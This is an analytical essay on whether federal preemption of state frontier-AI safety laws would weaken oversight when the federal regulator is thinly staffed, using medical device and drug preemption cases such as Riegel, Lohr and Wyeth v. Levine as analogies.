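# Federal Preemption of State AI Safety Laws When the Federal Regulator Is Thinly Staffed

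## The question and the terms it needs

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate the companies that build AI. When their laws conflict, federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. It follows from the Supremacy Clause, the passage of the Constitution that makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption has long been routine in the regulation of drugs, banks, airlines and cars. AI has brought it back into dispute because the states acted before Congress did.

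Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They are California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable, but since 2025 its members have repeatedly proposed overriding the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported one such draft in September. However, the three main frontier AI bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The federal body closest to regulating frontier AI today is CAISSI, a Commerce Department center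 that tests advanced models on $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

If Congress bars the states from acting and leaves the job to an office of that size, fewer people may end up watching AI companies than before. That concern may be right, but it depends on several assumptions about what the states were doing, what the federal agency can do and how companies respond.

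### Express, field and conflict preemption

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for Congress, sorts the case law by how Congress shows its intent.

- **Express preemption** happens when Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and on that ground the Supreme Court stopped a state from enforcing guidelines for airfare advertising.
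- **Field preemption** needs no such clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. The Court used it in 2012 against an Arizona statute that made it a state crime for noncitizens to break the federal duty to carry registration papers.
- **Conflict preemption** removes state laws that clash with federal ones. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both. A state law can also fall because it stands in the way of a federal aim, even where a company could comply with both.

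A federal rule can displace a stricter state rule. Arizona's law was preempted even though it only added a state penalty to a federal duty. In a 1947 case about grain warehouses, the Court held that federal law displaced state claims even if the federal standards were laxer.

How much state law an express clause displaces depends on its exact wording. The federal meat inspection statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Court read that to strike down California slaughterhouse rules that companies could have followed alongside the federal rules. The railroad safety statute, unlike the meat statute, ties preemption to what the federal government has actually done, because states may regulate until it issues a rule "covering" the same subject. The Court therefore blocked a lawsuit over excessive train speed, because federal speed limits existed,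 but let the same plaintiff sue over poor warning devices at the crossing, because the federal rules did not cover them.

When a statute is unclear, the Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety law. Adkins and colleagues find that the Court applies this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. A state defending an AI law against such a clause could not count on the presumption.

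### Floors, ceilings, moratoria and savings clauses

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, leaves in place state laws that give consumers greater protection. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more, as the Federal Meat Inspection Act does. The difference matters more when the federal agency is weak, because a state that thinks the agency is failing can write and enforce a stricter rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

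In a September 2026 letter, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate for a floor (ARI 2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three frontier laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A floor would therefore not necessarily make developers duplicate all their paperwork.

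A moratorium is a ban on state rules for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included one for AI. Negotiators shortened it from ten years to five before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Bullock (2025) objected in *AI Federalism* that the moratorium would have removed nearly all state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that combines a ban with a federal framework.

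Replacing state law with nothing can be reasonable. Bullock points to the Airline Deregulation Act, where Congress decided that competition would serve passengers better than regulators, so it cut federal control of fares and routes and barred the states from stepping in. The act was narrow, leaving alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. It was meant to weaken public control of airfares, so it would be odd to call that result a failure of oversight. Most supporters of the AI moratorium, by contrast, wanted the state laws gone first and promised a federal framework later. If that framework never came, or came without the staff to run it, the result would be a loss of oversight that few of them had argued for.

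A savings clause lists the state laws or lawsuits that a preemptive statute still allows. Some clauses preserve whole categories of state law. Others provide that a company can be liable under state law even if it complies with federal law. Still others preserve existing remedies, which are the ways an injured person can get redress in court.

Savings clauses protect less than their wording suggests, and their wording alone does not predict which suits courts will allow. Under the savings clause in the federal car safety statute, meeting federal standards does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case and that governs most injury suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. The Court relied partly on the savings clause to hold that the statute's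 express preemption clause did not reach such suits, but still blocked the suit as an obstacle to a federal plan that let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. Eleven years later, it allowed a suit against Mazda over a rear seatbelt. Federal rules had offered carmakers a choice there too, but the Court judged that choice to be a minor part of the federal scheme.

### Five functions of oversight

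Oversight covers five functions:

- setting rules
- gathering information
- inspecting
- punishing violations
- compensating victims

A statute can displace some of these and leave the rest with the states. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, for example, so a state cannot write its own safety code for reactors. Yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Court upheld a state-law award of punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory after plutonium contaminated one of its employees. Congress had created no federal remedy for people hurt in nuclear accidents, and the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress would have closed the state courts to them without saying so. States could not set safety rules, but their courts could still compensate victims and award punitive damages, a blunt form of punishment. In 1990 the Court also let a nuclear worker sue under state law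 over retaliation for reporting safety problems. Such suits protect a source of safety information, though the Court did not rest its ruling on that ground.

Pesticide law divides authority over labels more finely. A state may not require a label that differs from the federal one, but it may let people sue for damages when a company breaks a state duty that matches the federal duty, even though federal law gives them no right to damages. Medical devices are closer to the reverse of the nuclear case, because states have mainly lost the power to allow injury lawsuits.

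The functions also depend on one another, which makes partial displacement harder to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, a 2012 report on a leading device case, records the argument that lawsuits can uncover facts that a manufacturer kept from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because each side must hand over documents before trial. If that is right, a statute that takes away only compensation also takes away some information. For AI, the dependence may run the other way. According to AEI's summary, the state frontier laws deal mostly with transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Displacing them would first deprive the states of information, which would make it harder to punish anyone for an incident.

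### The argument in four premises

The worry about a thinly staffed federal regulator can be written out as an argument:

1. **Preemption removes oversight that was working, not only law on paper.** Evidence that the displaced states had rarely collected information, inspected, brought cases or won compensation would refute this.
2. **The federal agency has less capacity for the task than the states it displaces.** A federal agency with more staff, money, expertise and legal power for the same workload would refute this.
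3. **The agency will not grow in time to fill the gap.** A record of Congress funding and staffing federal regulators soon after it displaced the states would refute this.
4. **Less enforcement changes what firms do.** Firms that escaped state enforcement and carried on just like similar firms still subject to it would refute this.

Therefore oversight weakens.

The first three premises are enough to show that less oversight takes place. The fourth shows why that loss matters to people outside the agencies, and it needs statistical evidence the most.

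People who favor preemption dispute more than one of these premises. Against the second, they argue that federal agencies concentrate expertise and see the whole country, while state officials and juries see one case or one part of the country. The George W. Bush administration said much the same about FDA scientists and juries in the debate over medical devices. That argument addresses the quality of the staff, but the premise is about capacity, which also depends on how many staff there are, what powers and information they have, and how much work is waiting. A large agency can have excellent scientists and still assign almost none of them to the product in question, so comparisons should use dedicated staff rather than total staff.

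Supporters of preemption in the device debate disputed the fourth premise, arguing that market pressure would make companies improve their products even without the threat of lawsuits. Opponents feared that companies would respond slowly to dangers that appear after a product goes on sale. Both are predictions about how companies behave, and either could hold in some industries but not others.

The first premise is hard to judge for AI at the moment. Two of the three state laws have not taken effect, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, treats many choices about how to implement it as still open. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. Losing laws that require little of companies matters less, but Congress also has less reason to preempt them.

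Bullock is pessimistic about the third premise. Once state laws are blocked, the industry already has what it wanted, so Congress has less political reason to trade a federal framework for preemption. This seems plausible, but it is a political forecast, and the history of other industries is a better guide to whether federal capacity follows preemption.

The premises can hold for one function and fail for another. For example, a federal agency may write better technical rules than any state could but have no way to compensate injured people. The conclusion also doesn't depend entirely on the second premise, since even a strong federal agency would replace several enforcers with one, leaving no other enforcer to make up for its mistakes. And someone could accept the whole argument and still favor preemption because they think a single set of national rules is worth some loss of oversight.

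Much of the best evidence on the fourth premise comes from difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new law with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If, to use invented numbers, defaults rise by 5 percentage points among borrowers of lenders freed from state law and by 2 points among borrowers of lenders still bound by it, the estimated effect is 3 points. This estimate is reliable only if defaults in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new law, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it.

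## What the medical device statute took from the states

Medical devices are a good first case for the four premises because a few states were reviewing devices before the federal government had the power to. In 1976 Congress displaced much of that state law and made the FDA responsible for reviewing devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court read the statute's preemption clause to bar many injury lawsuits too, although the members of Congress who wrote it had apparently never discussed that.

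### Device law before 1976

A 1938 federal statute required companies to clear new drugs, but not devices, with the FDA before selling them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026), the agency could seize a mislabeled or adulterated device, or get a court order against it, only once the device was on the market. Congress left any other regulation of devices to the states.

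The states relied mostly on injury lawsuits. A patient could sue a manufacturer for negligence, or under strict liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took care. A wave of lawsuits followed the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) draw on a House report that linked the device to 16 deaths by mid-1975 and counted more than 500 lawsuits by early 1976. By October 1984 the manufacturer had settled or litigated about 7,700 cases. Lawsuits can compensate people and punish a company, but they start after the injuries. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority in *Riegel*, noted that many people saw the episode as proof that lawsuits could not manage the risks of dangerous devices.

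Several states regulated devices directly as well as allowing lawsuits. Scalia cited a count of 13 state statutes on medical devices as of 1976. The House committee behind the federal bill considered California's the most comprehensive it knew of. The state's Sherman Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Law, adopted in 1970, required manufacturers to get state approval for every new device before sale and to follow good manufacturing practices. It also let the state inspect their factories. The committee reported that intrauterine devices needed California's clearance under the law, so the state had made some use of it.

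It is unclear how much California used its authority over medical devices. Neither the *Riegel* opinions nor the FDA's rules on state device law give a staff count, budget or number of devices reviewed for California or any other state. California had the legal power to set rules, gather information and inspect, which is part of what the first premise requires. The second premise requires a comparison of state and federal capacity, and these records don't contain enough information to make one for devices in 1976. They therefore don't prove that Congress displaced better-staffed state regulators. Most states had no device program to displace, so FDA review gave patients there oversight they had never had.

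### Three classes and two routes to market

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA power to regulate devices before they reach patients, and sorted devices by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, only have to meet general controls like labeling rules. For Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, the FDA can add special controls like performance standards. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves and pacemaker pulse generators, sustain life, matter a great deal to health, or carry a potential unreasonable risk of injury.

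The full review for a Class III device is premarket approval, or PMA. The manufacturer submits every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that it knows of or should know of, along with a full account of the components, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA can send the application to outside experts and ask for more data. It approves the device if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, weighing probable benefits against probable harms. A dangerous device can pass if the alternatives are worse. Under a humanitarian exemption, for instance, the FDA approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness.

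Congress let pre-1976 devices stay on sale until the FDA called for their approval, so that they would not have to leave the market while the agency worked through them. That alone would have given the makers of old devices an advantage over newcomers, so Congress also let in any new device that the FDA finds "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt. This process is called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the act. The manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing and compares its product with an existing one. A dangerous new device can be cleared this way if the old device it matches is also dangerous.

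The two routes require very different amounts of FDA review. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited an average of 1,200 hours for a PMA application and 20 hours for a 510(k) notification. Both figures come from a 1987 congressional hearing, and the Court was still citing the 1,200 hours in 2008, so they are better evidence of the gap between the routes than of current review times.

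Congress expected the FDA to finish the PMA reviews fairly quickly, but it didn't. Each application took a lot of work, the number of devices kept growing, and the agency had what the Supreme Court called "internal administrative and resource difficulties". A 1983 House report found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices had entered the market since 1976 as substantial equivalents. In 1990 the share was still 80%. Across all classes, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) in 2005 and granted PMA to 32.

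The device statute bears on the third premise, that federal capacity will not grow in time. Fourteen years after Congress displaced state device rules, four in five new high-risk devices were still reaching the market without the review Congress had designed for them. Staffing was one cause, but manufacturers also had good reason to prefer the quicker route. Whether a device had gone through the full review later determined which patients could sue.

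### The wording of section 360k(a)

The preemption clause, section 360k(a) of title 21 of the United States Code, bars a state safety requirement for a device if that requirement differs from a federal one or adds to it. How much state law the clause displaces depends on a few of its phrases.

- "No State or political subdivision of a State" takes in cities and counties along with the states themselves.
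- "Establish or continue in effect" reaches laws that states already had in 1976, such as California's, as well as later ones.
- "With respect to a device intended for human use" might suggest that the clause reaches only laws written about devices. The plaintiffs in *Riegel* argued this, since the duty to take reasonable care binds the makers of every product. The majority answered that a state applying its general duty to a catheter is continuing that duty in effect with respect to the catheter.
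- "Any requirement" plainly includes a statute or regulation. Whether it includes the duties behind an injury lawsuit is the point on which the later cases turned.
- "Different from, or in addition to, any requirement applicable under this chapter" means that there has to be a federal requirement for the state's to differ from. A state rule identical to the federal one survives.

The state requirement must also relate to the device's safety or effectiveness, or to some other matter that a federal requirement for the device covers.

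The FDA's regulations, *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements* (eCFR, 1978), narrow the clause further. Under them, state law is preempted only where the FDA has "specific counterpart regulations" or other requirements specific to the particular device. Federal law therefore limits the states only where the agency has acted, much as it does under the railroad safety statute.

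The same regulations list the powers states keep. A state can license device manufacturers, require access to factory records for its inspectors, license the professionals who dispense devices and set terms for the devices it buys. General laws such as electrical codes still apply. So the 1976 act mainly took away the states' power to set rules and left them much of their power to inspect. But inspections are less useful if the state cannot hold the factory to a stricter standard than the FDA's.

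### Asking the FDA for an exemption

Section 360k(b) allows the FDA to exempt a state requirement from preemption if it is more stringent than the federal one. The agency may also exempt a requirement that "compelling local conditions" make necessary, as long as complying with it would not put the device in violation of federal law.

A state has to request an exemption itself, and it can do so only for a law it has already adopted in final form. It sends the FDA the text of the law, a comparison with the federal rules, an account of the problem the law addresses and information on how an exemption might affect public health and interstate commerce. The FDA then publishes a proposed regulation that would grant or deny the request. Anyone interested can ask for a hearing, and a final regulation follows. Under the rules in the eCFR, the FDA must refuse an exemption, even for a stricter law,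 if it concludes that granting one would not serve public health, taking into account the burden on interstate commerce. It can also revoke an exemption later.

According to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Riegel*, the House report gave California's requirements as an example of what the federal government "should authorize to be continued" if the state applied properly. But *21 C.F.R. § 808.55 California* lists exemptions from preemption for only two sections of the state's Business and Professions Code. The FDA refused exemptions for eight sections of the Sherman Law as they applied to devices, for a further section as it applied to hearing aids, and for a California rule that adopted outside quality standards for ophthalmic devices.

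The entry gives no reasons. The eight refused sections are numbered between 26207 and 26641, but Scalia placed California's premarket approval law at sections 26670 to 26693. The entry therefore establishes that California never got an exemption for that law, but it does not record a refusal.

Other states fared no better, except on hearing aids. By 1995 the FDA had granted 22 exemptions, and the Supreme Court found that all of them concerned hearing aid sales. Even in this field, Massachusetts failed to get most of what it sought. It required hearing aid buyers to get a medical evaluation, which federal rules let adults waive, and a hearing test. The state applied for an exemption in June 1978, and the FDA largely refused in October 1980. Massachusetts sued and lost. The federal appeals court held that the power to exempt is "plainly discretionary", as the Congressional Research Service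 recounts, and accepted the FDA's judgment that hearing tests were not needed for reasonable assurance of safety or effectiveness.

The FDA revised its exemption rules in August 2022, when it opened the way to over-the-counter hearing aids. The eCFR text of June 2026 lists no exemptions, only the ones the FDA refused California. The exemption procedure offered states little protection against a weak federal regulator, because a state that thought the FDA was too lax had to persuade the FDA to grant the exemption.

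### *Lohr*: a pacemaker that the FDA had not reviewed for safety

The statute's effect on lawsuits was still unsettled when the Supreme Court took up the question in 1996, in a case about a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic notified the FDA of its Model 4011 lead in October 1982, and the agency cleared it through 510(k) the next month. In its letter, the FDA told Medtronic that clearance was not approval and that implying otherwise would be a violation.

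Lora Lohr received one of these leads in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic under Florida law over the lead's design, manufacture and warnings, and Medtronic argued that section 360k(a) barred the whole case.

The Supreme Court let all of the claims proceed. On design, it reasoned that 510(k) review is "focused on equivalence, not safety", and that the FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form, so Florida's law had no federal design requirement to contradict. The justices split 5 to 4 on the manufacturing and labeling claims, which were harder because federal rules covered both subjects. The majority found those rules too general to displace state law. The manufacturing rules covered nearly every device in under ten pages and included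 requirements such as an adequate organizational structure. The Court added that a state may award damages for breach of a duty that parallels a federal one, since the threat of damages only gives a manufacturer another reason to obey the federal rule.

However, five justices thought that the duties behind an injury suit could count as "requirements", so other patients' claims could still be preempted. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast the deciding vote, explained why using the example of a hearing aid. Suppose a federal rule requires a 2-inch wire. It would clearly preempt a state regulation requiring a 1-inch wire. A jury finding that a manufacturer was negligent for not using a 1-inch wire would have the same effect on the manufacturer, and Breyer saw no reason to give one jury more power than a state legislature. On this view, Lohr's claims survived only because there was no specific federal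 requirement for her device.

### *Buckman*: lying to the FDA

*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned orthopedic bone screws. Injured patients sued a consulting company that had helped the manufacturer get FDA clearance. They alleged that the FDA had received misleading information and would not have cleared the screws if it had known the truth.

The Court held that federal law barred the claims, relying on conflict preemption rather than section 360k(a), as the Congressional Research Service explains. Only the United States can sue to enforce the federal statute, and the Court thought that private suits over fraud on the FDA would interfere with the agency's own choices about how to police fraud. It also worried that applicants would face heavier burdens if they had to deal with the FDA under the threat of suits under fifty states' injury laws.

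The screws had gone through 510(k), like Lohr's pacemaker lead. A patient with such a device could therefore still sue over a bad design, but not over lies told to the FDA to get it cleared. This removed one check on the information the FDA receives, which matters more when an agency is short of staff because it then relies more on what applicants choose to tell it.

### *Riegel*: a catheter with full approval

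The device in *Riegel* was Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter, which received premarket approval in 1994. Charles Riegel had surgery in 1996 to open a blocked coronary artery. The catheter's label advised against use in arteries as diseased and calcified as his and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. His doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, alleging defects in the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

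The Court ruled 8 to 1 for Medtronic. Scalia's majority opinion held first that PMA, unlike 510(k), imposes requirements specific to a device. Under PMA, the FDA reviews the device for safety, and the manufacturer then has to build it almost exactly as approved. The opinion held second that "requirement" includes common-law duties, as five justices had already said in *Lohr*. The Riegels wanted to hold Medtronic liable under New York common law even if it had met every federal requirement. Their claims failed because they would have added to the federal requirements.

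Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought this reading went against the statute's purpose. She argued that Congress had acted because devices were hurting people, and that it added the preemption clause to deal with state approval systems like California's. She saw nothing in the record to suggest that it also meant to end lawsuits. Federal law gives injured patients no right to damages, so the majority's reading left many of them without a remedy, and she found it hard to believe that Congress would do that without comment. Scalia replied that the words of the clause have this effect, and that a statute does not need a committee report to confirm what its text says. If the Court had to guess at motives, he wrote, the text suggested that Congress worried more about patients who would go without new devices if fifty states' injury law applied to every innovation.

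Ginsburg's best evidence was the history of drug regulation. The FDA had reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938, in a process at least as rigorous as PMA, and patients had continued to sue drug companies throughout. She concluded that Congress saw no conflict between federal approval and state lawsuits. Scalia concluded the opposite, because Congress could have written a preemption clause for drugs too but wrote one only for devices. He also doubted that every lawsuit over an approved drug could proceed.

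Scalia and Ginsburg also disagreed about juries. Scalia argued that a jury sees only the patient a device injured, not the patients it helped, while FDA experts weigh both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief in the case cited the FDA's fear that lawsuits would lead to unscientific warnings and drive useful products off the market. In response, Ginsburg quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that even thorough review can miss a device's problems and that lawsuits add a separate layer of protection. By 2008 the agency had changed its position. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, a filing from an interested non-party, supported Medtronic. Ginsburg thought the agency's change of position deserved little weight, and Scalia said he did not need to rely on it.

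Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with Ginsburg's history and said that the idea of Congress trading compensation for innovation was the Court's own policy argument. He still voted for Medtronic on the central issue, the meaning of the text, because common-law duties are requirements in the ordinary sense of the word. So the decision does not show that anyone in Congress weighed the loss of compensation and accepted it. Members later introduced three bills to overturn the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report, but it still stands.

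Under *Lohr* and *Riegel*, whether patients can sue depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. Patients lost most of their claims over devices that went through the full PMA process but kept them over devices that went through the short one. This is more sensible than displacing state law whether or not the agency has done anything. It also affected few products, because the FDA sent so few devices through PMA. But those products include some of the riskiest, and a review before sale cannot catch a defect that appears only after years of use. Ginsburg pointed out that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges after approval.

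### The narrow gap for parallel claims

The majority still allowed what lawyers call parallel claims. Section 360k(a) displaces only state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, so a state can still award damages when a manufacturer breaks a federal requirement that matches a state duty. *Buckman* limits these claims further, because a claim also fails if it is really an attempt to enforce the federal statute privately. Lower courts call what remains a "narrow gap", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes. The manufacturer must have broken a federal requirement, and the patient must be suing over a state-law duty that exists independently of the federal statute.

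Suppose the FDA grants premarket approval to a heart lead with insulation 0.5 millimeters thick. The factory ships a batch with only 0.3 millimeters of insulation, which cracks and injures a patient. She can sue for negligent manufacture because state law has long required careful manufacture, and in this case that duty requires nothing beyond what the FDA approved.

Now suppose the factory made her lead exactly as approved and the insulation cracked anyway. Her expert testifies that 0.8 millimeters would have held and that a careful company would have used it. This claim fails even if the expert is right, because a verdict for her would require a thicker layer than the FDA did. She also can't sue by alleging that the company hid bad test results from the FDA, because *Buckman* bars that claim.

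The Riegels had one claim of the kind that survives preemption, which was that Medtronic had made the catheter negligently by failing to follow federal standards. The trial court allowed that claim and a claim that Medtronic had broken an express warranty, but later ruled for Medtronic on both without a trial. Neither claim was before the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2012 that courts do not always agree on which manufacturing claims are parallel.

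A patient whose device met its specifications has few other options. The FDA can order a manufacturer to repair or replace a device or refund its price. But the Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the agency rarely if ever used these powers, that patients apparently could not invoke them, and that they did not cover compensation for injuries.

### Suing over reports that never reached the FDA

The most contested parallel claims concern reporting. Manufacturers have to tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and when it malfunctions in a way that could do so if it recurred. A patient may argue that her doctor would have chosen another device if the company had reported earlier failures. Because the FDA relies on these reports to learn about problems after approval, such lawsuits could help the agency as well as the patient.

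Courts disagree about whether state-law claims that a device maker failed to report problems to the FDA can proceed. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that several courts had allowed them where state law also imposes a duty to give adequate warnings. Other courts find no matching state duty, because state law usually requires a company to warn doctors or patients, not a federal agency. They may also treat the claim as private enforcement of the federal statute, which *Buckman* forbids. The Supreme Court has not directly decided the question.

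The most detailed survey of the split, published by Bexis on the *Drug and Device Law* blog in 2025, lists six federal appeals courts with binding decisions against reporting claims and three that allow them if state law recognizes them. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, is on both lists because the outcome depends on the state's law. Connecticut's highest court has recognized a duty to report to a regulator like the FDA, so in 2022 the Second Circuit allowed a claim under Connecticut law. Most New York decisions have found no such duty, and claims under New York law generally fail. The survey takes the defense side and openly omits some rulings that favor patients, so its count probably overstates how settled the law is. The Third Circuit is among the six, but its decision concerned reports to the Federal Aviation Administration, and in June 2025 a federal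 trial court in New Jersey, which is in that circuit, let a device claim proceed.

A patient who defeats the preemption defense can still lose the case. Courts that allow these claims have required patients to identify specific incidents that the company failed to report, and to explain how a report would have reached their doctors in time to prevent the injury. The second requirement can be difficult to meet because the FDA does not have to publish the reports it receives.

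## Whether courts ask if the federal agency did its job

The outcomes of *Lohr* and *Riegel* depended on whether the FDA had reviewed a device for safety, not on whether it had enough staff to review it well. A state defending its own law might argue that staffing should count, because an agency that can't do the work shouldn't displace states that can. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided a case on that ground, but it has often asked whether the agency had made any decision about the risk in dispute. An understaffed agency makes decisions about fewer risks, so thin staffing can matter indirectly.

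### Reading the statute or looking at the agency's work

On one view, courts should read the statute and leave questions about the agency's capacity to Congress. The Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme however well or badly it is administered, and Congress sets the agency's budget. Judges also have no standard for how many reviewers are enough, and nobody could plan around a state law that came back into force whenever Congress cut a budget. Justice Samuel Alito took roughly this position in his dissent in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Supreme Court case about a drug label. He wrote that the FDA had found the drug safe as labeled, "whether wisely or not", and argued that a state jury could not overrule it.

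On the other view, federal law should displace state law only where the agency has examined the specific risk. The usual argument for taking decisions away from juries is that experts have already weighed the risks and benefits. If no expert has, a jury's verdict doesn't contradict any expert's judgment. But courts then have to reconstruct how much thought an agency gave to a risk decades ago, and a company with an approved product can't be sure what the approval protects it from.

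Congress can make preemption depend on what the agency has done, as it did for railroad safety. Even a judge who cares only about the text must then look at the agency's actions. Cases are harder when Congress wrote no preemption clause, or wrote one without saying what counts as federal action.

### Drug warnings the FDA never considered

Because the device clause does not cover prescription drugs, drug companies have to argue that state law conflicts with federal law, as Wyeth did in *Levine*. Diana Levine went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000 and received Phenergan, Wyeth's antinausea drug, by "IV push", an injection straight into the vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A slow drip would have removed almost all of the risk. A Vermont jury found that the label should have carried a stronger warning about IV push and set damages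 at $7.4 million.

Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label barred the suit, but the record of that approval was weak. Wyeth applied for a revised label in 1981, and the FDA approved it in 1998. In between, the agency suggested new wording on injections into arteries, and Wyeth submitted a version of it in 1988. The FDA never addressed that submission, and in 1996 it told the company to keep the existing text. At least 20 patients had suffered amputations like Levine's since the 1960s, yet the trial court found no evidence that the FDA or Wyeth had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between IV push and drip.

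The Supreme Court ruled for Levine, 6 to 3. Justice Stevens's majority opinion contains the Court's clearest statement that an agency's lack of resources bears on preemption. He wrote that the FDA "has limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market" and that manufacturers know far more about their own products. He cited an advisory committee that found the agency's budget and staff inadequate in 1955, the year the FDA first approved Phenergan. Three reports from 2006 and 2007, one by the FDA's Science Board, had reached similar conclusions. He also wrote that lawsuits uncover hazards the agency has missed and give companies a reason to disclose them.

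The passage about the FDA's resources probably did not decide the case. Wyeth lost because an FDA regulation let it strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, so it could have obeyed both Vermont and federal law. It also lost because Congress had known about lawsuits over drugs for 70 years and had never barred them. Both points would have held even if the FDA had had twice the staff, unless the agency had used the extra people to consider the stronger warning and refuse it. The FDA's resources helped explain why Congress might have wanted lawsuits to continue, but the Court did not make understaffing a test.

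The majority also gave no weight to the FDA's opinion that its label approvals displaced state law. The agency had put that opinion in the preamble to a 2006 regulation, after saying in 2000 that the regulation would not preempt any state law. It neither invited comment on the change nor explained it. Stevens wrote that an agency rule with the force of law can displace state law, but that the preamble's claim was a "mere assertion".

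Alito replied that the FDA's label decisions have the force of law, and that the agency had known about the dangers of IV push for decades. His best point was that the FDA can compare risks across many drugs. Its labels for several chemotherapy drugs, including an injectable form of mustard gas, allowed IV push even though those drugs do far more damage when they leak.

Ten years later, in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court spelled out what a company has to prove. More than 500 people who took Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax and broke their thigh bones in an unusual way had sued the company for not warning of the risk. In 2008 Merck had asked the FDA for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused that wording because stress fractures might not be the same as the thigh fractures doctors were reporting. It invited Merck to resubmit,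 but Merck withdrew the application. The FDA ordered a warning about the thigh fractures in 2011.

Merck argued that the 2008 refusal showed that the FDA would have rejected any adequate warning. The Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. The FDA must also have refused by using a power Congress gave it, such as formally rejecting a label or taking some other action with the force of law. The justices sent the case back for a judge, not a jury, to apply that test.

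Under *Albrecht*, state law stays in place if an overworked FDA never answers. The delay hurts the manufacturer, which remains liable for omitting a warning it could have added. But the test depends on whether the agency decided, with little weight given to how carefully it did so. If the FDA has the relevant information and formally refuses a warning, the refusal appears to count the same whether a team studied the question for a year or one reviewer spent an afternoon on it.

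Three justices, in a concurrence by Alito, thought that the FDA's inaction could sometimes support preemption as well. Since 2007 the FDA has had a duty to start a label change when it learns of a new risk that it thinks belongs on the label. If it considers the information and does nothing, Alito reasoned, it has presumably decided that no change is justified. This inference is weaker when an agency has a long backlog, because inaction may only mean that nobody has reviewed the information yet.

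Makers of generic drugs have a much stronger defense. Their labels must match the brand-name label, so they can't add a warning on their own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that this restriction barred failure-to-warn suits against them, even though the FDA had not refused the warning the patients wanted. A patient could therefore sue over a brand-name drug but not over its generic copy, even if the FDA had paid little attention to the risk. In conflict cases, the agency's effort matters mainly when the company had some freedom to do what state law required.

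### Studying a risk and leaving it alone

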